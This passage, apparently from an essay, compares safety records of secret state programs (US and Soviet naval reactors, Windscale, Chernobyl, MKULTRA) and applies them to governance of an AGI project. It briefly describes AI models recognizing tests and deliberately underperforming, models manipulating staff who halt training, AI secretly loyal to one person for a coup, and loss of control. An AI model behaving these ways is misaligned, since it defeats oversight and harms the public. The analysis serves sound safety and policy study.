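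The Soviet record is much worse. On July 4, 1961, the cooling system of the missile submarine K-19 sprang a leak. The reactor had no built-in emergency cooling, as the Norwegian environmental group Bellona (2003) points out, so crewmen went into the reactor compartment to improvise some. Eight of them died of radiation sickness, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear-Powered Ships*. A cooling failure on K-27 killed nine people in 1968. In 1985, an explosion on K-431 killed ten when workers refuelling the reactor lifted its lid and pulled the control rods up with it. Workers on K-11 had made much the same mistake 20 years earlier.

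The National Interest's *Chernobyl At Sea* counts ten Soviet submarines that had nuclear accidents, plus K-11, and no American ones. If both fleets had been equally accident-prone and had run their reactors for equally long, the chance of all eleven accidents being Soviet would be (½)¹¹, or about 1 in 2,000. The Soviet Union built more nuclear submarines than the United States, but not nearly enough to explain the gap.

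### What Rickover did differently

Hyman Rickover, a naval officer and engineer, ran the American naval reactor program from 1949 to 1982. His office was responsible for each reactor from design to disposal, an arrangement that is now law. Because he stayed so long, he had to fix his own designs when they failed. Naval officers usually change jobs every few years, so an officer who approves a weak design has often moved on by the time it fails.

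Rickover personally interviewed every officer who wanted to join. Trainees spent about six months in classrooms and another six running a reactor on land before they went to sea. He also put his own engineers in shipyards and contractors' factories, where they reported directly to him and could reject bad work.

Hyman Rickover was unusually independent of the admirals who wanted submarines at sea on schedule. He held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, and his allies in Congress protected him so well that the Navy could not remove him by its normal procedures, according to WordDisk's *Naval reactor*. His inspectors tested crews regularly, and a crew that failed could lose permission to run its reactor.

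Rickover was willing to accept delay. The submarine Seawolf went to sea in 1957 with a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, which leaked. Rickover replaced the reactor with a water-cooled one, which kept the submarine out of service for nearly two years. The Soviet navy kept building submarines with liquid-metal reactors even after the deaths on K-27, which had one. Rickover's program was still fast. Nautilus, the first nuclear submarine, sailed in January 1955, six years after he took charge.

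General American military discipline doesn't explain his results. In January 1961 an Army reactor in Idaho called SL-1 exploded after one of its three operators pulled a control rod too far out by hand, and all three died. The Navy lost two nuclear submarines in the 1960s, Thresher and Scorpion, with 228 people aboard, apparently to causes other than their reactors. After Thresher sank, the Navy introduced strict checks on hulls and pipes, and it has not lost a submarine that passed them.

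The program also had reasons for caution that Hanford's managers lacked. American nuclear warships visit more than 150 foreign ports, and those ports could turn them away after one bad accident. The program has published annual environmental reports since the 1960s, although its reactor designs are still secret. Government reactor experts outside the program reviewed the designs, but their advice was not binding.

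The good record has outlasted Rickover by more than 40 years, so it didn't depend entirely on one exceptional man. But it required giving one office a great deal of power, which has its own dangers. In 1985 the Navy censured Rickover for accepting gifts from a submarine builder.

### Windscale and the withheld report

Britain started its own bomb program after the United States ended the two countries' wartime nuclear cooperation in 1946. It made plutonium at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, in two reactors called piles. Air passed through their graphite cores to cool them, then left through chimneys about 400 feet high.

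The original Windscale design had no chimney filters. When a young scientist, Terence Price, worried about what a fire might release, the chairman of the design committee told him, "Don't be so silly lad", according to Nuclear Engineering International. Sir John Cockcroft, who ran Britain's main nuclear research laboratory, took Price's side. By then the chimneys were largely built, so the builders had to put the filters at the top. Engineers mocked the filters as "Cockcroft's follies", but *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (Hampshire, 2025) credits them with preventing a much worse disaster.

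The government then wanted a hydrogen bomb, which required tritium. Windscale had to make the tritium on a very tight schedule in reactors designed only for plutonium, and temperatures in the fuel channels began to jump unpredictably, as Sun describes.

Neutrons also knock carbon atoms in graphite out of place, which stores energy in the core. Operators periodically released this energy by carefully heating the graphite. On October 8, 1957, they heated Pile No. 1 a second time while parts of it were still getting hotter. Their only written instructions were a memo of less than a hundred words. The fuel caught fire, probably about two days before anyone realized. Operators turned up the fans to cool the core, which fed the flames. They tried carbon dioxide and then water, and the fire died down after they switched off the fans.

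Pile No. 1 released roughly 20,000 to 50,000 curies of iodine-131. Officials quickly stopped the sale of milk from 17 nearby farms, and later from an area of 500 square kilometres, according to IOP Publishing's *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents*. Hanford had released more iodine-131 than that in October 1945 alone, before anyone there knew that milk was the main danger. McGeoghegan, Whaley and colleagues followed 470 men who fought the fire or cleaned up afterwards in *Mortality and cancer registration experience of the Sellafield workers*. They found no measurable effect of the fire on the men's health over 50 years, though a study that small could easily miss a modest effect.

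Sir William Penney, who had led the design of Britain's bomb, finished an inquiry within about two weeks of the fire. The Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Windscale, wanted to publish his full report, even though it criticized the Authority's organization. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan refused because he was negotiating to restore nuclear cooperation with the United States and feared the report would endanger the talks, according to a journal editor quoted by EUTERP, a radiation protection network. The government published a simplified version that partly blamed the operators, and kept the original secret until 1988. The agency that had made the mistakes was more open than the elected government, whose reasons for secrecy were mainly political.

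In Parliament, Harold Davies asked for an independent committee to investigate such accidents. Macmillan replied that nearly all the real experts worked for the Authority (Hansard, 1957). A state that monopolizes a technology may also employ nearly everyone able to check it. Britain later set up a separate nuclear inspectorate, but one of its first inspectors, Ronald Gausden, was an expert from inside the program who had managed the piles at the time of the fire.

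Haste explains much of what went wrong at Windscale. Engineers designed the piles before they understood the energy stored in graphite, and the demand for tritium made the piles harder to control. But operators had released the stored energy several times before 1957, so managers had years to write better instructions.

### Chernobyl and the earlier warnings

The Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine made electricity, so an arms race can't explain why its fourth reactor exploded on April 26, 1986. The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet type with a graphite core and water cooling. Planners had compared three types of reactor for the site. They rated the RBMK worst on engineering and economic grounds, but chose it because the equipment was easier to get, according to a Soviet commission's report reprinted in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). (The IAEA is the International Atomic Energy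 Agency.)

The RBMK had two dangerous faults. Steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so when more of the cooling water boiled, the chain reaction could speed up and boil still more. The control rods, which were supposed to stop the reaction, had graphite sections attached below them. When a fully raised rod started to drop, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly sped up the reaction there. The operators had raised almost all the rods during a badly planned test at low power, so pressing the emergency stop probably helped to destroy the reactor.

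In 1975 a reactor near Leningrad similar to Chernobyl's suffered a partial meltdown, but the IAEA found that the Chernobyl operators did not know what had caused it. *The Soviet Union's pre-Chernobyl nuclear safety record*, which counts at least thirteen serious accidents at Soviet power reactors before 1986, blames their ignorance on a policy of treating accidents as state secrets. The IAEA attributes it to poor communication between the organizations that ran the plants and doesn't mention an order to keep quiet.

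Secrecy can't explain the failure to act on the second warning. In 1983, staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered the fault in the control rods. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants about it and promised changes, but never made them. Many people apparently thought the dangerous conditions would never occur. The IAEA also blames a regulator too weak to resist pressure for production, which shows that managers can rush even without a rival.

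After the Chernobyl accident, Soviet officials told foreign experts in Vienna that the operators had broken the rules, but did not mention the fault in the control rods. The experts found this plausible, then revised their account in 1992, after Soviet investigators had published the evidence. By then engineers had redesigned the rods, cut the time they took to drop from 18 seconds to 12, and added a much faster emergency system. But even with more openness, IAEA inspectors found no safety culture at the Leningrad plant in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, according to PNNL, an American government laboratory.

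### Research that a manager would refuse

Secrecy inside an organization can also change which experiments its staff start. *Secret Innovation* (Joseph and Poznansky, 2024) models a researcher who wants to test a controversial idea and a manager who must approve its eventual use. In an open agency, the manager must also authorize the test, and takes most of the blame if it causes a scandal. In a secret agency, the researcher can run the test quietly and ask for approval only if it works.

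Suppose that both people care equally about costs and benefits. Let λ be the chance that the test succeeds, V the value of the idea if it does, k the political cost of the test, and c the political cost of using the idea. Whoever makes a decision bears its full cost, and the other person bears a smaller share, x. Then:

the manager approves an open test if λ(V − c) > k

the researcher runs a secret test if λ(V − xc) > k

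With invented numbers, let λ = 0.3, V = 10, c = 6, k = 2 and x = 0.2. The manager would refuse an open test because the expected gain, 0.3 × (10 − 6) = 1.2, is less than the test's cost of 2. The researcher would go ahead in secret because the researcher's expected gain, 0.3 × (10 − 1.2) = 2.64, is more than 2.

In the model, the manager may also prefer not to know about the test, even when looking would take no effort and reveal everything. A manager who discovers the test has to stop it and gains nothing. A manager who never asks can expect 0.8, which is 1.2 minus a small share of the blame for the test (0.2 × 2).

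Joseph and Poznansky illustrate the model with MKULTRA, the CIA's search for methods of mind control, which American officials believed the Soviet Union and China had already mastered. In 1953 the agency's director, Allen Dulles, put the chemist Sidney Gottlieb in charge, with $300,000 exempt from normal financial controls. Gottlieb's team gave LSD to people without their knowledge. In one operation, sex workers lured men to a safe house in San Francisco, where CIA staff drugged and watched them.

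Frank Olson, a civilian Army employee, apparently jumped from a hotel window to his death after the team secretly drugged him. Dulles sent Gottlieb a letter criticizing his judgment, but the CIA did not widen its investigation and the experiments continued. Gottlieb later destroyed the files on the orders of Richard Helms, by then the agency's director.

This behaviour fits the model, but Gottlieb never explained why he kept the details from his superiors. Helms also knew more than Dulles did, though it isn't clear how much more.

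Joseph and Poznansky think this kind of secrecy is good for innovation on the whole. Their other case is CORONA, the first American spy satellite, which the CIA developed in secret after the Air Force would not properly fund it. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 also changed officials' minds about satellites, so secrecy may only partly explain the innovation.

In the model, secret agencies try more bad ideas but drop most of them after testing. Dropping an idea afterward doesn't prevent harm when the test itself hurts people, as it did in MKULTRA. The plutonium injections during and after the Manhattan Project were similar, except that senior medical staff took part and those kept unaware were mainly the patients and the public. The model doesn't explain Hanford's iodine releases or Biopreparat, because the people in charge had approved both.

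### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

The US Atomic Energy Commission made plutonium for weapons, and from 1954 it also had to promote and regulate private nuclear power. In 1956 its advisory committee of reactor experts said it could not yet be sure that Fermi 1, a reactor planned near Detroit, would be safe. The commission approved construction anyway and withheld the committee's letter. Congress responded by requiring the committee to publish its reports on reactor licences. Fermi 1 partly melted down in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

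In 1965 the Atomic Energy Commission's researchers estimated that a major reactor accident could be worse than they had thought. The commission did not release their work until 1973. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, was meanwhile planning what he called a campaign of "sober rebuttal" against critics of nuclear power, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

In 1974 Congress passed a law to split the Atomic Energy Commission. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the licensing of civilian reactors. The weapons plants went to a different agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy and kept inspecting its own plants. Congress did not create an independent safety board for them until 1988, and the board could only make recommendations.

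The split is a rough test of outside regulation, and afterwards the civilian reactors did better than the weapons plants. But the weapons plants were also older and more secret, so regulation can't explain the whole difference. The split also didn't prevent the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the new regulator had kept some of the old commission's promotional attitude. Rickover's office had an excellent record even though it both built reactors and judged their safety.

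### Are some accidents unavoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that certain technologies will have serious accidents however well people manage them. These technologies are complex, so small faults combine in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled, so one failure quickly causes the next and operators have little time to step in. Safety devices may not help, because they add complexity. Three Mile Island was his main example.

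A group of researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, were more optimistic. They studied organizations that did dangerous work with few accidents, such as air traffic control and the crews of aircraft carriers. They attributed this safety to backup systems, constant training, leaders who put safety first, and junior staff with the authority to stop an operation, an explanation that became known as high-reliability theory. Rickover's program fits this description fairly well, except that he gave his subordinates less discretion.

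In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons. No weapon had ever caused a nuclear explosion by accident, which seemed to favour the optimists, so Sagan searched for near misses and found many. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off an alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

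Backup systems also created risks. In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule, an American base in Greenland with a radar for detecting missile attacks. The bomber had been circling there so that, if communications with the base failed, its crew could report whether the base was still standing. If a bomb had exploded at the base, commanders might have mistaken the accident for a Soviet attack.

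Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained this history better. He also found that military organizations learned poorly from near misses, because officers had reasons to hide embarrassing errors and secrecy limited who heard about them. An optimist could reply that the safeguards worked, since the fighters never took off, but it is hard to say how much of the good record was luck.

Neither theory helps much to explain the worst harm at Hanford and Mayak. Managers decided to release Hanford's iodine and the waste that entered the Techa River, so these releases were not accidents caused by a surprising combination of faults.

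### The cases side by side

| Case | State-run | Secret | Racing a rival | Outside review | Safety outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric ignition, 1942–45 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Correct answer |
| Hanford, 1944–49 | Yes, through contractors | Yes | Yes, with a lull after 1945 | No | Huge iodine releases, then a sharp fall |
| Mayak, 1948–57 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Overexposed workers, poisoned river, tank explosion |
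| Soviet biological program | Yes | Yes | Mostly imagined | No | At least 66 deaths at Sverdlovsk |
| MKULTRA | Yes | Yes, even within the CIA | Mostly imagined | No | People drugged without consent |
| US naval reactors | Yes | Designs, but not releases | Yes | Advisory | No known harm from reactor accidents |
| Soviet naval reactors | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | About 11 accidents, at least 27 deaths |
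| Windscale, 1957 | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Reactor fire |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Partly | No | Weak | Reactor explosion |
| Cutter vaccine, 1955 | No | No | Rival firms | Weak | 10 deaths, 164 cases of severe paralysis |
| Bhopal, 1984 | Minority stake | Partly | No, but cutting costs | Weak | Thousands of deaths |
| Boeing 737 MAX | No | Partly | Yes, Airbus | Weak | 346 deaths |
| US airlines since the 1990s | No | No | Yes | Strong | Very safe |
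| US nuclear power since 1979 | Mostly not | No | Little | Strong | No further meltdowns |
| AI companies, 2026 | No | Partly | Yes | Only by invitation | Break-ins, little known harm so far |

State ownership was neither necessary nor sufficient for disaster. The plant at Bhopal was mostly private, and Rickover's naval reactors avoided disaster under state ownership. Secrecy was not sufficient either, since the designs of those reactors were as secret as almost anything at Hanford. Racing was also neither necessary nor sufficient. Bhopal was a failing plant that its owners wanted to sell, and American airlines compete hard but rarely kill anyone.

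These counterexamples refute only the claims that a given feature always causes harm or that harm never happens without it. Each feature could still make harm more likely, and changes within a single case are better evidence of that. Hanford cut its iodine releases while it was still secret and state-run, which points to haste as the main cause of the earlier peak. At Sverdlovsk, secrecy probably caused some of the deaths, because doctors didn't know what they were treating, but it doesn't explain why the spores escaped.

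Of the explanations in the table, a lack of outside review fits the cases best. None of the worst cases had a strong, independent reviewer, and the two industries that had one became much safer. But the ignition calculation and the naval reactors turned out well without one. Societies that allow strong reviewers may also be safer for other reasons, such as courts and a free press. The Soviet Union accounts for four of the fifteen rows, all of them bad, so its political system is a serious alternative to every explanation in the table.

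The cases are also famous, so secret programs that never hurt anyone are probably missing. With only fifteen cases, some combination of features could easily fit the pattern of harm by chance.

Two conditions together seem a plausible cause of the harm at Hanford, on the Techa and at Bhopal. The people making the decisions were not the ones who would suffer most from a mistake, and the people who would suffer didn't know enough to object. Rickover, by contrast, could expect to answer for an accident himself, and he had the authority to prevent one. This explanation works less well for Louis Slotin at Los Alamos, who understood the danger, controlled the experiment and was standing closest to it.

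## How far the record applies to an AGI project

The American and Soviet navies both ran secret, state-owned reactors, but reactor accidents killed sailors only in the Soviet navy. That contrast supports a third view in the dispute, that a project's design matters more than who owns it. People who take this view also doubt that we can learn much about AI from a few twentieth-century weapons programs.

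Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought think good and bad versions of a single project differ much more than one project differs from several. A single project could be a monopoly run by a few people with great influence in the government, or an accountable body with firm limits on its power. Competing companies could face rules that waste their safety researchers' time, or rules that reliably prevent disasters. Hadshar and Davidson can easily pick the better version of each arrangement but find it hard to say which arrangement is better overall.

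Ord warns against relying too heavily on the bomb's history. He treats it as another traveller's account of a nearby country, "not as a map to one's destination". The Manhattan Project built a weapon during a total war, whereas AI is not primarily a weapon and companies may lead its development. Chance also mattered a great deal. The American committee's chairman had filed away a British report on the bomb without showing it to his scientists. The American program might have stayed small for longer if Mark Oliphant, a physicist in the British program, had not flown over to ask why nobody had answered the report.

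One of the differences Ord described in 2022 has since shrunk. He hoped that AI would avoid the dynamics of an arms race, but by 2024 a commission that advises Congress was recommending a race to AGI.

### Seven safety features

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven features that could reduce the risks of a US government project. She takes no position on whether to centralize. Most of the features would address a failure in an earlier program.

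The first feature is information escalation, which means getting warnings to the leadership quickly. Technical staff would report at fixed intervals, whenever they increased computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed capability. They would send urgent warnings through a channel like CRITIC, which American agencies have used since 1959 to alert the president to threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with a safety decision could stay anonymous by having someone else argue their case. Gorbachev had no such channel in 1990, when he asked about the Soviet biological program and got a very selective answer.

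Pause protocols would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run immediately, much as Toyota's factory workers can stop the production line. A longer halt would need approval from more senior people. Whoever carried out a halt would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The project would also set limits in advance that would require work to stop if crossed. The Green Run at Hanford had such a limit for weather, but Jack Healy went ahead when conditions didn't meet it. Healy was on the safety staff, so a power to halt would have helped only if a colleague had used it.

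Congress would give a board of civilian technical experts legal authority to forbid the project from training a larger model or using a new one internally. Before each major stage, staff would have to present a safety case and get a supermajority of the board to accept it. The Manhattan Project's scientists had much less power. In 1945 four physicists advised the committee that considered how to use the bomb, but they were not full members and their advice was not binding. Even the safety board that Congress created for the weapons plants in 1988 can only make recommendations.

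Separate teams would handle auditing and risk monitoring. Auditors would check whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked. The monitoring team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each stage but would not decide whether to go ahead, so it would have less reason to underestimate the risk. Nobody independent seems to have checked the calculation behind Mayak's uncooled waste tank.

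A geopolitics division would estimate how close rivals were to AGI. It would be separate from the teams building AGI, since those teams could exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. Hastings-Woodhouse wants to avoid repeating the Manhattan Project's misjudgment of Germany, and a similar division might have challenged what the KGB told Soviet scientists about American biological weapons. The division would also plan for emergencies, including the theft of a model, a threat of war and an attempt by insiders to seize power.

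A verification project would develop ways to check that countries were keeping an agreement to limit AI. It could, for example, design chips that need a licence to run or chips that cannot join a large cluster. Rivals can work together on such tools. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested ways to monitor underground nuclear explosions. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so the Soviet Union could break it while assuming that the Americans were breaking it too.

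The last feature, a plan for automated research, would limit how much AI could speed up the project's own work and how much authority the AI could have. If AI made development 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review the work. None of the weapons programs faced this problem. The nearest parallel is probably Windscale, where operators pushed the reactors beyond what their designers had planned for to meet the demand for tritium.

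These rules would probably slow the project down. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so a project that followed the rules would have to pause until researchers could write one. A government that had set up the project to beat China would be tempted to drop the rules. A project's design therefore depends partly on why the government wants it.

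Companies could also adopt most of these features. OpenAI already requires staff to stop a training run if they can't quickly show that an alarm is false. But a company has to worry that a less careful competitor will overtake it, and Anthropic's 2024 safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if that happened. A single project could set one standard without fearing domestic rivals, though a foreign rival would give it the same excuse to lower its safeguards.

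### What selection does to the evidence

People know about Hanford, Mayak and Sverdlovsk partly because things went badly wrong there. A secret laboratory that ran safely for forty years would attract much less attention. The famous cases could therefore make secret programs look dangerous even if most were safe.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose there have been 20 secret state programs, and each had a 60 percent chance of a serious disaster if such programs are reckless, or a 20 percent chance if they are no worse than other organizations. Suppose also that the two possibilities seem equally likely at first. To apply Bayes' rule, we multiply those starting odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the programs are reckless than if they are not.

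If you picked three programs at random and all three had suffered disasters, the likelihood ratio would be (0.6 ÷ 0.2)³ = 27, and the probability that secret programs are reckless would rise from 50 to 96 percent.

Now suppose that a critic of such programs searches all 20 and presents three that had disasters. The critic can do this whenever at least three programs had one, which is almost certain if the programs are reckless and has a 79 percent chance if they aren't. The likelihood ratio is therefore only 1 ÷ 0.79, or about 1.26, and the probability that the programs are reckless rises to 56 percent.

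A historian could avoid this problem by studying all 20 programs, but some disasters might still be secret. If the historian found six disasters, that would be closer to the four we would expect from ordinary programs than to the 12 from reckless ones. But if half of all disasters were still secret, we would expect to know about only two from ordinary programs and six from reckless ones.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the programs are reckless |
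|---|---|---|
| None | | 50% |
| Three programs picked at random, all with disasters | 27 | 96% |
| Three disasters that a critic found among 20 programs | 1.26 | 56% |
| Six known disasters in 20 programs, none hidden | 0.04 | 4% |
| Six known disasters in 20 programs, half hidden | 22 | 96% |

The last two rows use the same count of disasters, but their answers are opposite because they rest on different assumptions about how much is still secret. Outsiders can't check those assumptions.

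Selection bias affects some of the real cases more than others. Sverdlovsk is famous because of its leak, but Hanford and Mayak would be famous anyway because they made the plutonium for their countries' first bombs. With Windscale, the record covers plutonium plants in the first three countries to test a nuclear bomb. A fairer sample would add France and China, which Ord lists as the next two, but their early plants rarely come up in debates about AI.

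Selection also matters less when comparing periods within one program. Hanford's iodine emissions fell from their peak while the plant was still secret and state-run, so haste seems to explain the peak. That is a good reading of Hanford whether or not it was typical, though other programs may have behaved differently.

Companies may be hiding accidents too. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups said that AI companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models. The letter doesn't identify any hidden incident. If companies have hidden any accidents, their safety record looks better than it should.

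### Where the comparison breaks down

Most of the harm at the plutonium plants came from radioactive gas and liquid waste, and an AGI project would produce neither. The number of curies Hanford released is therefore not direct evidence about AI. But how managers behave when a precaution would delay them could carry over to an AGI project.

Even the Manhattan Project's best safety work would be hard to repeat in an AGI project. The physicists who studied atmospheric ignition could use known physics to calculate an upper limit on the danger, but AI researchers have no comparable theory. They can test a model, but they can't calculate the most it could do, and a capable model might recognize the test and deliberately do badly. American reactor designers have to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody knows how to calculate such a figure for loss of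 control of an AI. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic has said making advanced AI safe could be anything from very easy to impossible.

The damage at Mayak was regional, and people could learn from it. Loss of control over AI might be permanent, which would leave no chance to correct the mistake. This difference weakens the evidence on both sides of the dispute. Hanford's managers accepted dangers that fell mostly on other people, and they might have been more careful about one that could kill everyone, including them. But the good safety record of competing airlines depends on investigating crashes and fixing their causes, which wouldn't help if no one could recover from the first catastrophe. Developers can still learn from smaller incidents, such as the break-ins of July 2026, if these resemble the catastrophe they want to prevent.

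Companies know far more about AI than they knew about atomic bombs in 1942. A merger would move many of their experts into the project, leaving fewer people outside who could check its work. Britain had this problem after the Windscale fire. Hastings-Woodhouse would look for board members at METR, at the nonprofit Redwood Research and at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small government body that tests models. Eminence in AI may not be enough, since most of the 111 AI experts in a survey she cites had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk.

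Spies defeated the Manhattan Project's secrecy. In 1944 Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet bomb program, noted that the latest batch of stolen documents ran to about 3,000 pages. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet program one or two years. The Soviets also learned from published material. The first edition of the official American account mentioned that fission products could poison a reactor, the problem that had shut down the first reactor at Hanford. Officials removed the sentence from the second edition, and Soviet readers who compared the two editions realized that the missing sentence was important.

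Ord expects that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, a leading AI project's main ideas would reach rivals within about two months to two years. A developer that left its safety research until the end might then have almost no time to do it before rivals caught up. Ord accepts that Soviet spies had unusual advantages, such as communist sympathizers in Western universities. A modern project could also guard its model weights more easily than its ideas. But if Ord is roughly right, a project might give up outside review for secrecy and gain only a short lead.

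### Which catastrophe the evidence is about

The accident records mostly concern loss of control. They show whether managers looked for dangers, listened to warnings and accepted delays. The managers of an AGI project would need to do all three to keep control of its systems.

A project could concentrate power without any accident, by controlling its AI perfectly and using it to rule. For that risk, the more relevant history is how officials treated people who didn't know enough to object, such as the patients injected with plutonium, the farmers near Hanford and the people the CIA secretly drugged.

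Much of this deception served no urgent need, and researchers were still keeping the truth from surviving plutonium patients in the 1970s. An AGI project might therefore deceive people even if it had no rivals.

Deceiving patients is a much lesser abuse than taking over a country. No American weapons program used its bombs to seize power, and in 1947 the Army handed the atomic plants to a civilian agency. But a bomb is little use for running a government. Anyone who seized power in 1947 would still have needed soldiers and officials to obey them, whereas AGI might be able to do much of that work.

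Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that centralizing would do more harm than good, mainly because of this risk. Competing developers have the skill and motive to expose each other's misconduct. They also have to sell their best systems to keep up, whereas a single project could keep its best systems for itself. A single project would probably also work more closely with the government, because a president has limited attention and could give more of it to one project.

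Hadshar and Davidson also worry about secret loyalties. Insiders might train an AI to serve one person while it appears to serve everyone. With fewer independent experts around, the secret loyalty might go unnoticed until that person used the AI in a coup.

The law could limit a single project's power by letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, and by forbidding the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But Hadshar and Davidson ask what would make the project obey such rules once it had become extremely powerful, and they have not seen a plan they consider nearly strong enough. Competition is harder to escape, because a company that withholds its best products loses customers to its rivals.

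Their verdict depends partly on how likely loss of control is. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, lower than many other researchers' estimates. As an invented example, suppose that centralizing would cut the risk of losing control by a fifth but raise the risk of a power grab from 5 to 10 percent, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. For someone who puts the initial risk of losing control at 10 percent, centralizing removes 2 percentage points of risk and adds 5. If the initial risk is 50 percent, it removes 10 points and still adds 5.

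Hadshar and Davidson accept that they could also be wrong about security, since it might be possible to protect one project from theft but not several.

### Between one project and an open race

An international project would reduce the danger that one government ends up in control. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes one modeled on Intelsat, the organization countries set up to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. Members would need the project's permission to train their own very large models.

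Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, so no single government could take the whole model. The United States would need other members' support for major decisions, such as releasing a model or choosing the company that builds it. The project would also set principles for the AI's behaviour that prevent it from being loyal to any one country or person.

The international plan would make a cover-up harder, because officials from nine countries would have to keep quiet. But more partners create more chances for spying. Klaus Fuchs, one of the most valuable Soviet spies, reached Los Alamos as part of the British delegation, and Alan Nunn May, another Soviet spy, worked in Canada. The note's writer has also become more hesitant about the plan, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI safe.

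Another option is to centralize only some of the work. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that a central project could do the initial training and safety testing, then give many private companies access to models nearly as good as its best, which the companies would refine and sell. Alternatively, companies could do all the training themselves but need a central body's approval before building a much more capable system.

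The draft SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives have proposed, would leave the companies competing but place government evaluators inside them. The evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before release. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against outsiders. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the act with two other bills, which would rely on independent verification organizations to check the companies.

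The draft would also address the race between American companies by letting CAISI require them to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. This resembles the common rule in Gan's model, which slows every lab without merging them. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from one sponsor's office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling", because states could adopt stricter rules.

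Government evaluators would provide the outside review that Hanford and Mayak lacked. They would also be more independent than auditors whom the companies choose. The Super Intelligence Force's demand that leading developers hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026 may be weaker for this reason. Most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months, but the commerce secretary would get emergency power to halt dangerous work almost immediately.

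The evaluators' independence would also depend on the department they worked for. The Commerce Department promotes American business, so it could face the same conflict as the Atomic Energy Commission, which had to promote nuclear power while regulating it. The limits on growth would not bind Chinese developers, and a secretary who feared falling behind China might set the limits too high to slow anyone down.
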